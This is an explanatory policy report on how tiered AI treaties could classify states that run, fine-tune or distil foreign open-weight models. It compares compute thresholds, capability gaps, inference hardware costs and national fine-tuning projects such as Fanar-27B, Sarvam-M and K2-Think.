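# Near-frontier AI without domestic compute: how treaty tiers could treat states that download, fine-tune or distil foreign models

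## Treaty tiers, their indicators and four example states

A tiered AI treaty would sort states into classes, or tiers, each with its own obligations. States in a low tier might only have to report the AI hardware they own, while those in a high tier might also have to admit inspectors to their data centres or accept a limit on the size of the models they train. A state would graduate, or move to a tier with heavier obligations, once it met a set criterion.

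The best-known treaty with tiers is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, which places different duties on nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a device before 1967, so a state that tests one today does not join them. A fixed date would work badly for AI, where a state can quickly change its position by downloading a model. A tiered AI treaty would need a measurable criterion instead.

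No such treaty is in force. In 2024 the 193 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which commits them to closer cooperation, and in August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). Singapore went further in September 2026 by proposing a framework convention, a kind of treaty that usually sets aims and procedures first and leaves the numbers to later protocols. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thinks it is too late to ask for a pause but sees a use for institutions that set safeguards and standards (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). Even the UN's role is disputed. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee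 approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The United States and the European Union had objected to the text.

Rules for sorting states into AI tiers are therefore design options, which the published drafts only approximate. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only states complying with the safeguards of an international AI agency may import the most advanced chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. Their treaty separates parties from non-parties, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Both proposals sort states by membership or compliance, and neither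 moves a state into a stricter tier because its AI has become more capable.

### How a state comes to have a model

A current AI model is a large network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Training adjusts the weights until the model does well on examples. Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a question. Most of the cost of a new model comes from pre-training, the first stage of training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by over 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

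Treaty drafts repeatedly use two units. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures the total arithmetic in a training run. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that performs up to 989 trillion of these operations per second. A small cluster can reach the same total FLOP as a large one if it runs for long enough.

A state can obtain a strong model without pre-training one. It can download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may copy and run. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) points out that the producer of such a model can neither revoke access to it nor monitor its use. A state can also fine-tune the downloaded model, which means training it further on new data, usually with far less computation than the original training run took. A third route is distillation,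 in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Because it needs a teacher, distillation cannot by itself surpass the best existing model, but it can spread that model's abilities even when the teacher's weights are secret.

All three routes draw on inherited compute, the computation others have already used on a model that a state takes over or learns from. The nuclear precedent offers little guidance on whether a treaty should count that computation against the state that benefits from it, because a reactor can't be copied the way a model can.

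### Counting inputs or testing models

A treaty body could sort states by either of two kinds of indicator. Input indicators measure what goes into AI development, such as training computation or the number of chips. Capability indicators measure what a model can do, such as its score on a set of tests. One such score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining results from many benchmarks into a single number. A model's ECI score can be compared with two reference points that change over time. The frontier consists of the most capable models in existence at a given date, or in practice the most capable released models, since outsiders cannot test the rest. The public baseline is the capability of the best open-weight model that anyone can download at that date.

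At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring AI capability, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for evaluation and verification systems that let states assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that they mostly measure computation instead.

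This preference is reasonable because training a large model requires computation, and more computation tends to produce a more capable model, a regularity that researchers describe with "scaling laws". Two people can also calculate the amount of computation independently. Before a run starts, a common approximation is to multiply six by the number of weights and by the number of tokens, or text fragments, in the training data. A model with 250 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens thus takes about 3×10^25 FLOP. Afterwards, an auditor can check the figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Ten thousand H100s working at half their peak speed need about 70 days to reach that total. If a developer declares a far smaller run on a cluster that was busy for those 70 days, something is wrong with the declaration.

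*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, adds that a high threshold leaves small firms and academics alone, because only a few organisations can pay for runs that large. It recommends treating the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, not as a measurement of risk. Enforcement is easier because the chip supply chain is concentrated. By the United Nations panel's count, a single firm holds 80% or more of the world market at several steps, including lithography machines (ASML), leading-edge chip production (TSMC) and chip design (Nvidia). The EU and the US have both used compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26.

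Belfield grants that regulating by capability would be more direct, but developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, when someone may already have stolen it or done harm with it. This is a strong argument for compute thresholds when a company is planning a new training run. It is much weaker when a state downloads a finished model, because anyone can test the model before the state runs it. The argument assumes that whoever has a capable model also used the compute to train it.

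Counting compute would at least sort states clearly. The *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cites University of Oxford research finding that only 32 countries host data centres with the computing power that advanced AI development needs, and more than 150 have none. Computing power is also concentrated within the small group. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. These figures exclude secret clusters, but those would have to be enormous to change the overall pattern. A treaty that tiered states by domestic computing capacity could put the United States and China at the top and most of the world at the bottom, but the states at the bottom could still download the same open-weight models as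 everyone else.

### The thresholds in published proposals

There is less agreement on how much computation should trigger a duty. In the drafts that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation starts at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and some drafts set several thresholds. Tolga Bilge's draft would reserve all training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban all training above 2.5×10^25 FLOP. But these are tiers of models, and they apply to every state in the same way.

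*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight more detailed proposals. Four concentrate on verification and leave the threshold open. The four that give numbers are the draft by Scher and colleagues and three other texts from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

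| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Limits on computing speed or cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, and any modification that raises capability | licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, prohibition above 10^19 |
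| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, prohibition above 10^20 |

One H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the speed limits in the last column correspond to clusters of about 100 to 100,000 chips.

The strict limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference, partly because the drafters have different aims. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence, and they deliberately chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They estimate that training took about 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight models. Their draft would have prohibited both runs, while neither would have reached the 10^25 FLOP threshold for a licence proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. The draft by Scher and colleagues also has a separate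 figure for post-training, which covers any further training of models that predate the agreement.

Every FLOP figure in the table applies to an act of training. Downloading a model costs no FLOP at all.

### Four invented states

The four states below illustrate the difference between the two kinds of indicator. The states and their scores are invented.

State A downloads the best open-weight model, runs it on 64 H100s and trains nothing. Its model is 8 ECI points below the frontier, so the public baseline is too. At the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues, about $500,000 for 16 chips, its hardware costs some $2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, of which State A owns about one part in 270,000. State A could not have made its model itself. At half their peak speed, its chips would need a year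 to perform 10^24 FLOP and four years to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1.

State B runs only a small model of 32 billion parameters (weights), which its own engineers distilled domestically from the outputs of a larger model. The small model is strong in mathematics but far below the frontier overall. A treaty body that tested State B on mathematics would rate it much higher than one that used a general index.

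State C also starts from an open-weight model, but then rents a cluster in another country and uses 2×10^25 FLOP there to train the model further. This would take 10,000 H100s about 47 days at half speed. The resulting model is within 4 points of the frontier and better than any the public can download.

State D is the kind of case compute thresholds were designed for. It trains its own model from scratch, at home, with 3×10^25 FLOP. The model is 15 points below the frontier and 7 points below the public baseline, so State D has spent heavily on a weaker model than the one State A got for free.

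That money was not necessarily wasted. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that being able to run somebody else's model cheaply does not give a nation the capacity to train, adapt or align models itself. State D has the engineers, the cluster and the experience of a full training run, so its next model may be much better, while State A would have to wait for the next release. If developers stopped publishing the weights of new models, State A would keep what it had but fall steadily further behind.

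Of the four states, D has spent the most computation, followed by C and then B, while A has spent none. C has the highest ECI, and A's is well above D's. Which states should carry heavier duties depends partly on the purpose of those duties. There is reason to look hardest at C and A if the concern is what a state could do with AI this year, but at D, and perhaps C, if the concern is who might build the next frontier model.

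It also depends on what a treaty body could find out. Inspectors who counted chips and training runs inside each country would easily find State D's cluster and would see 64 chips in State A running only inference. They could entirely miss State C's training on a foreign-owned cluster unless the owner reported it. Testers with access to the models would notice A and C at once. But State A's score measures the model it downloaded, and any other state running the same file in the same way would get the same score.

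## Running a downloaded open-weight model: distance from the frontier and hardware needed

State A's model can be no better than the best model anyone has published. In 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek. The frontier models were mostly American and closed, meaning that outsiders could use them only through services the developer controlled. Researchers usually express the gap as the number of months since the best closed models were at the level of today's best open ones.

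### How many months behind

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. Its repeat of the analysis for January to May 2026 found a lag of four months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. Eight points is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

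For each day in the period, Epoch takes the open model with the highest score so far and finds the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The lag is the number of days since then. To test significance, Epoch recalculates the index many times on resampled test results and treats an open model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This threshold favours open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026 but could still count as level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 the previous November. If Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months.

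Most other tests show a lag of more than four months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers skills useful for cyberattacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with older American models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports on an earlier CAISI test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's more recent results.

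| Measured by | Ability tested | Open models covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general (ECI) | best available since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general (ECI) | best available since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026, reported by Digital Watch | general | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | general | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
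| Epoch AI, September 2026 | reasoning about furniture assembly | open models generally | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

It is hard to tell from these figures whether the gap is growing. The gap in cyber skills had been shrinking, and AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. But two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made an unusually large jump in April 2026, and AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would repeat it. Epoch's longer lag in October may partly reflect that jump.

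A model's measured distance from the frontier depends on the choice of test as much as on the date. When Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages (front-end coding). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) agreed that K3 was at the frontier in some kinds of programming. However, it was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath's hard mathematics problems. Combining the available results gave K3 a provisional ECI of 155.5 and a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

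Public benchmarks also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. A developer can train on public questions, or keep adjusting a model until it does well on them, but neither helps much with unseen questions. Epoch AI suspects that makers of open models do more of this than their closed rivals, which is one reason it thinks its own estimate of the gap may be too low. Private benchmarks may, however, understate how well open models perform, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on a third party's servers, where a faulty set-up can lower the score. But a careful tester can compare several hosts, so this probably explains only a small part of the difference between public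 and private results.

Epoch's second reason is that developers do not always release their best models. According to scaling01, Anthropic staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though perhaps not to the final version. The public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, about 15 weeks later. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released that month, scored 156.6. Counting only released models would therefore have placed the frontier about 4 points too low. An unreleased model does not always change the lag in months, though. K3 scored so far below Mythos Preview that including Mythos Preview does not change the date on which closed models passed K3's level.

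A lag of four months is therefore close to a minimum. Six to eight months fits the private benchmarks and CAISI's results better, and the uncertainty complicates any tier line drawn near the public baseline. A state that depends on downloads may care more about how long it will have to wait for someone to publish a model as good as today's frontier. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would reach the level of Mythos Preview in late December 2026, about 8.6 months after Anthropic announced it. The trend for Chinese developers as a group pointed to 11 months.

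### Memory for one copy

To run a model, a state must first fit the model's weights into the memory of its chips. The memory needed is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter, which is one byte at 8-bit precision and half a byte at 4-bit. Lower precision saves memory but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so it needs 671 GB at 8-bit precision. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so nine of them could hold the weights.

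Kimi K3 is about four times as large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights, which take up 1.4 TB and need 18 H100s to hold them. At 8 bits, the weights would take up 2.8 TB and need 35 H100s. According to the cloud company Spheron, the file for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same size as K3's.

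K3 is a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. It uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, so it calculates with only 104 billion parameters at a time. But the next token may need different experts, so all 896 have to be in memory.

SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* explains that Moonshot left some parts of the model at higher precision. The real file is therefore 1.56 TB, which raises the minimum from 18 H100s to 20. The cloud company Hyperstack used 32 when it ran K3 the day after the weights came out, as described in its *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). Its software cut every layer into equal slices, one for each chip, and K3's dimensions allow only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 slices. With 16, each slice would be too big for an 80 GB chip.

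At the hardware price given earlier for State A, a cluster of 32 H100s costs about $1 million and is twice the size at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. State A's 64 chips could hold two copies of K3. Newer chips have more memory, so a state needs fewer of them. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, K3 "can barely fit" on one server with eight Nvidia B300s and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s.

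A state that can accept older capabilities needs much less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

### From one copy to a million agents

A state can hold a copy of K3 without being able to serve it to a whole country. Hyperstack's 32 H100s served a single user at 5.8 tokens per second. K3 always reasons before it answers, so a short word problem about splitting a restaurant bill took between 34 and 57 seconds. With four users at once, each got 3.5 tokens per second. The software would accept up to 49 requests at a time, but the memory left after loading the weights had room for only about 140,000 tokens of text. Divided among 49 requests, that is less than 3,000 tokens each, while a single agent on a long task can fill several hundred thousand.

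Part of the trouble was that Hyperstack's servers communicated over ordinary Ethernet. On 16 closely linked GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, vLLM reached 118 tokens per second for one user, and 370 when a small second model drafted several tokens ahead for K3 to check. Moonshot recommends 64 or more closely linked chips.

For some purposes, such as developing a handful of cyberattacks, a state would need only one slow copy of a model, not a national computing programme. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

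Published speed tests allow a rough estimate of how many chips a state would need to run a million AI agents, if each agent is a copy of the model that writes continuously. The cloud company Lambda ran Kimi K2.6 on a server with eight B200s and gave it 32 requests at once. The server produced 1,408 tokens per second, or 44 per request, so each chip supported four agents. That figure is probably too pessimistic, because the server could have handled more requests. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300s, vLLM (2026) measured 2,816 output tokens per second per chip. At 44 tokens per second per agent, each chip would support 64 agents. This is probably too optimistic, because a chip running that many agents may serve each one more slowly, and the test used short texts. The last row of the table uses Hyperstack's limit of 49 requests without adjustment, though those agents would be very slow and have almost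 no room for context.

| Model and chip | Agents per chip | Chips for 1,000 agents | Chips for 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300 | 64 | 16 | 16,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 on B200 | 4 | 250 | 250,000 |
| Kimi K3 on H100 | 1.5 | 670 | 650,000 |

The chips in the first two rows are much faster than an H100. vLLM found a 10- to 20-fold improvement over chips of the H100's generation on work that mixes reading and writing, so even the most favourable row corresponds to at least 160,000 H100s. That is about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, for a model weaker than K3.

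SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) gives rental prices of $2.26 to $3.00 per B300 per hour. If the chips in the first two rows rent for the same prices as the B300, a thousand agents running continuously would cost $0.3 million to $6.6 million a year, and a million agents would cost $0.3 billion to $6.6 billion.

Ordinary users are far cheaper to serve than agents, because most of them are idle most of the time. In SemiAnalysis' tests, which imitate agents writing software, a B300 handled 6,083 tokens per second while giving each user 50. The total includes text the model reads as well as text it writes, so dividing it by 50 does not give the number of users per chip. Total use is a safer basis for an estimate. Suppose a million people each use 100,000 tokens a day, including the text the model reads. That averages 1.16 million tokens per second, which 190 B300s could handle,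 or 570 if demand at the busiest hour is three times the average. At SemiAnalysis' lowest price, $0.10 per million tokens, this would cost about $10,000 a day. Chat involves more writing and less reading than these tests, so it would require more chips than estimated here.

Serving each user faster also reduces a chip's total throughput. At 200 tokens per second per user, the same chip handled only a quarter as many tokens in total as at 30. Older chips may not reach even 30 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on H200* (2026) covers 35 set-ups on the H200, the H100's larger-memory successor, and lists no result at that speed or faster.

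Two states with the same model weights can therefore differ 10,000-fold in how much work they get from them, and testing the model would not reveal this difference.

### Renting instead of owning

A state with no chips can still use these models. It can rent a cluster abroad and load its own copy, as in Hyperstack's demonstration, where the 32 H100s cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. It can also pay a company by the token to run the model. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis. If nine-tenths of the tokens in the example above were input, serving the million users would cost $420,000 a day, about 40 times the price of renting the chips alone. In return, the state would not pay for idle chips or need engineers to run them. It could also pay for access to a closed frontier model, which would be better than the public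 baseline, without possessing any weights.

Rented access can end suddenly. Hyperstack's price was for "spot" machines, spare capacity that the company takes back when needed. The developer of a closed model can ban a customer or withdraw the model, and a government could order companies on its territory to stop serving a particular state.

A state using an open-weight model at least keeps the file and can move it to another host. Hyperstack's servers each downloaded the full 1.56 TB of K3 in about 32 minutes, and the model was ready for use 11 minutes after the software started. A state that lost its host could be running the same model elsewhere within a few hours, if it found another willing host.

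That is plausible for one copy, or even for a thousand agents, because data centres in many countries could supply a few hundred chips. It is less plausible for a million agents, because so much of the world's computing power is in the United States and China that a state renting on that scale would probably need permission from one of them.

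## Fine-tuning a foreign model into a national one

A state that has downloaded a model can also change it. Governments often support such work because open models are weaker in their national language. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), the report on a model that a Qatari state institute adapted from Google's Gemma 3, says that Arabic has over 400 million speakers but makes up only about 0.5% of the text on the web. Teams in India, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have done similar work. Their reports let readers separate, at least roughly, what came with the download from what the national team added.

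### From base model to national model

Developers often publish an open model in two versions. The base version has only been pre-trained and continues whatever text it receives, while the other already follows instructions. National teams tend to start from the base version. Qatar's team chose the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, partly because it already knew some Arabic and partly because its licence allows others to adapt and deploy it.

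If the base model is weak in a language, a team can continue its pre-training on new text. Qatar's team used about 166 billion tokens of curated, educational and translated text. This training can make the model forget, because an update that improves its Arabic may damage something else stored in the same weights. Abbas and colleagues therefore made very small updates and kept almost half of the text in English. They also averaged the weights of three versions of the model, which takes no further training, and the averaged model did better in Arabic than any of the three.

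The next step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on questions with good answers to make those answers more likely. Much of the work is choosing the examples. India's Sarvam-M started from a French model, Mistral Small. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* reports that the developers collected 11.5 million prompts and discarded duplicates and weak ones until 3.7 million remained. They put about a third of these into ten Indian languages. Larger foreign models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote many of the answers.

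Reinforcement learning can train a model without written answers to copy, as long as there is a way to check the model's answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This suits mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check whether an answer is right. The problems also need to be the right difficulty. Sarvam AI picked problems that its model solved about 20% of the time and dropped any that it solved in all eight attempts, since the model had nothing left to learn from them.

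A team can fine-tune a model without updating every weight by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, which has 25 million weights, the correction can be the product of two narrow tables containing 160,000 numbers in total. Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* describes a typical use. Sarvam AI first fine-tuned a small Gemma model on a large, varied dataset, then used LoRA with a smaller, carefully chosen dataset to make the model's style and formatting more consistent.

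Anyone who holds an open model's weights can remove the developer's safeguards, so the risk depends on what the model can do rather than on what it refuses to do at release.

### Counting the computation

The same approximation works for fine-tuning as for pre-training:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Processing a token takes two operations per weight, one to multiply the weight by a number and one to add the result to a running total. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error. This takes four more operations per weight, two to calculate the weight's correction and two to pass the error back to the previous layer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the totals of six operations for training and two for inference in this way. LoRA avoids most of the correction calculations, so it needs about four operations instead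 of six, but its larger saving is in memory. Reinforcement learning needs about eight because the model has to generate each attempt before training on it.

For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count toward training compute. Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0 has about 700 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion at a time, according to Rakuten (2025). Training it on 100 billion tokens would take 2.4×10^22 FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 4.2×10^23 FLOP.

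For the Qatari model, Fanar-27B, the formula gives 6 × 27 billion × 166 billion, or about 2.7×10^22 FLOP, for the continued pre-training, roughly 1/150 of the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Abbas and colleagues report using 75,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $150,000 at the price Hyperstack paid for spare capacity. The work would take 12 days on all 256 of the team's H100s, or seven weeks on State A's 64 chips.

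However, 75,000 hours at an H100's peak speed would be 2.7×10^23 FLOP, ten times the result of the formula. Either the chips ran very inefficiently or, more likely, the hours include experiments that did not lead to the final model. Under a treaty, an inspector who saw only the chip-hours and assumed half of peak speed would estimate 1.3×10^23 FLOP, above the 10^23 limit that Scher and colleagues propose for post-training. The formula puts the same project well below that limit, though still above their monitoring threshold of 10^22.

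Sarvam-M probably took even less compute. Sarvam AI does not give a token count, but if the examples averaged 2,000 tokens and each was used four times, supervised training took about 4×10^21 FLOP, which would be too little to trigger monitoring.

Qatar has also trained a model from scratch. *Fanar* (2025), the report on the project's first generation, describes a model with 7 billion parameters and nearly a trillion tokens of training data. One pass through that data takes about 4×10^22 FLOP, more than the team later needed to adapt Gemma 3 into Fanar-27B. The other first-generation model was better than the 7-billion-parameter one, and Fanar-27B outscored that better model on every test in the team's main comparison. As in the contrast between States D and A, though on a small scale, the model trained from scratch took more computation and performed worse.

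### What the national teams added

The table gives scores in per cent. The Fanar rows compare the model before and after continued pre-training, and the Sarvam-M rows compare the finished model with Mistral Small.

| National model | Test | Foreign model | National model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-27B | average of English tests | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Fanar-27B | average of Arabic tests | 63.3 | 66.6 |
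| Sarvam-M | general knowledge, English | 88 | 87 |
| Sarvam-M | general knowledge, Indian languages | 64 | 79 |
| Sarvam-M | school mathematics, English | 92 | 94 |
| Sarvam-M | school mathematics, Indian languages in Roman letters | 44 | 82 |
| Sarvam-M | harder mathematics (MATH) | 69 | 81 |
| Sarvam-M | programming (LiveCodeBench) | 23 | 44 |

Qatar's team improved Gemma's Arabic by about three points and left its English almost unchanged. Abbas and colleagues also report a much larger gain, 9.1 points on a test of general knowledge in Arabic, but this is relative to the previous Fanar, which scored 58.3. Fanar-27B scored 67.4 and Google's own instruction-following version of Gemma 3 27B scored 67.7, so Qatar could have had the whole gain by downloading Google's model.

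Fanar-27B beats Google's version on several tests of Arabic language and culture, including a cultural alignment test that its developers designed (4.32 against 3.34). But it is worse at mathematics. It solved 7 of the 30 questions on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American school students, while Google's version solved 12.

Sarvam-M improved by much more. Its largest gain was on school mathematics problems in Indian languages written in Roman letters, from 44% to 82%. But Mistral Small already solved 92% of such problems in English, so the fine-tuning mostly extended an existing ability to Indian languages. The gain in programming looks more like a new ability, though part of it may come from Sarvam-M's "think" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering and so uses more computation.

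Fine-tuning did not give Sarvam-M more general knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it answered only 5% correctly from memory, against 72% when it could search Wikipedia. The developers also tried to add Indian-language tokens to Mistral's vocabulary so the model could write those languages in fewer steps. The change destroyed some of the model's knowledge, and extensive fine-tuning did not restore it. Sarvam AI concluded that it needed to pre-train its own models from scratch, and has since retired Sarvam-M in favour of the larger Sarvam-105B.

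Rakuten AI 3.0's performance cannot be divided between the base model and Rakuten's own work in the same way. Japan's government paid part of the training cost, but Rakuten (2026) credits only "the best from the open source community" and does not name a base. Coinlive reports that the model's configuration file points to DeepSeek V3. Without a confirmed base, there is no earlier score to compare against, so we cannot tell from Rakuten's good results in Japanese how much its own team contributed.

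### Mathematics, and where the gains stop

The UAE's K2-Think shows how far post-training can take a small model in one field. Researchers at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters and had no special training in reasoning. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *K2-Think*, report these results on two years of the AIME:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
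|---|---|---|
| after supervised fine-tuning | 79.3% | 72.1% |
| after reinforcement learning | 86.3% | 77.7% |
| with planning and a choice among three answers | 90.8% | 81.2% |

The last row describes a system in which one model writes a plan, K2-Think answers three times, and another model picks the best answer. Across four mathematics tests, the full system averaged 68.0%, slightly ahead of OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120B at 67.2%. But the rival models had no such help. With the same weighting, K2-Think alone averages 63.6%, which is impressive for its size but behind both gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek V3.1 (64.4%).

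K2-Think came within four points of GPT-5 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, it scored 10%, compared with 29% for GPT-5 and 19% for gpt-oss-120B. State B's small model, which is strong in mathematics but far below the frontier overall, is therefore a realistic example.

Some of what looks like mathematical skill may also be familiarity with the tests. In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues examined this problem in Qwen2.5, the model family that includes K2-Think's base. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data*, most of the family's progress on tests such as MATH-500 came from memorised questions, and the same methods failed on newly written ones. Memorisation by the base model can't explain K2-Think's score on AIME 2025, because the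 base predates the questions, but the fine-tuning data may not predate them.

Fine-tuning can raise a model's test score by more than it raises the underlying ability, even when the training data contains no exact copies of the test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on reworded test questions also improved performance on unseen questions from the same benchmark. Keeping some of a test's questions secret would therefore not fully protect a treaty body from inflated scores. Sarvam-M's mathematics scores need similar caution, because its developers used problems from GSM8K and MATH for reinforcement learning and then tested the model on the same benchmarks.

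Repeating the same kind of post-training soon brings smaller gains. Cheng and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning produced most of its gain in mathematics within the first third of the run, after which the scores levelled off. Reinforcement learning then raised the fine-tuned model's AIME 2024 score by only 5%. Applied directly to the Qwen base model, it raised the score by nearly 40%, but the result was still well below what fine-tuning alone had achieved.

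Beren, a developer at the AI company Zyphra, instead argues that supervised data mainly gives a model a starting point, and that the major gains in capability come from reinforcement learning. The two accounts can be reconciled, because K2-Think's supervised data consisted of worked reasoning from a stronger model, so K2-Think probably benefited from reinforcement learning that another developer had done. A team without such data would have to do more reinforcement learning itself, and Beren considers good practice problems and reliable checking the harder part of that work.

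Learning in this way also saves much more computation in a single field than across many. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that it could cut the computation needed for a given score on one mathematics test by several orders of magnitude, but probably only several-fold across a broad range of abilities.

This evidence doesn't settle how far State C could get, because its 2×10^25 FLOP of further training is more than 700 times what the formula gives for Fanar-27B, and no project described here comes close to that scale. The national models show that a small team can make an open model much better at a language or at mathematics for very little money. They don't establish whether anyone has taken a downloaded model past the public baseline in general ability, or whether a thousand times the computation would make that possible.

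The UAE has stopped relying on Alibaba's base model. For the next version, which MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls "fully sovereign", the university used its own 70-billion-parameter model, K2-V2. About 250 steps of reinforcement learning raised that model's score by 4 points on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. If each step used 256 problems, with sixteen maximum-length attempts at each, the reinforcement learning took about 2×10^22 FLOP, similar to Qatar's adaptation of Gemma. Unlike Qatar, the UAE also had to pay for pre-training, and it now has a team that has done it.

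## Distilling a foreign model through its outputs

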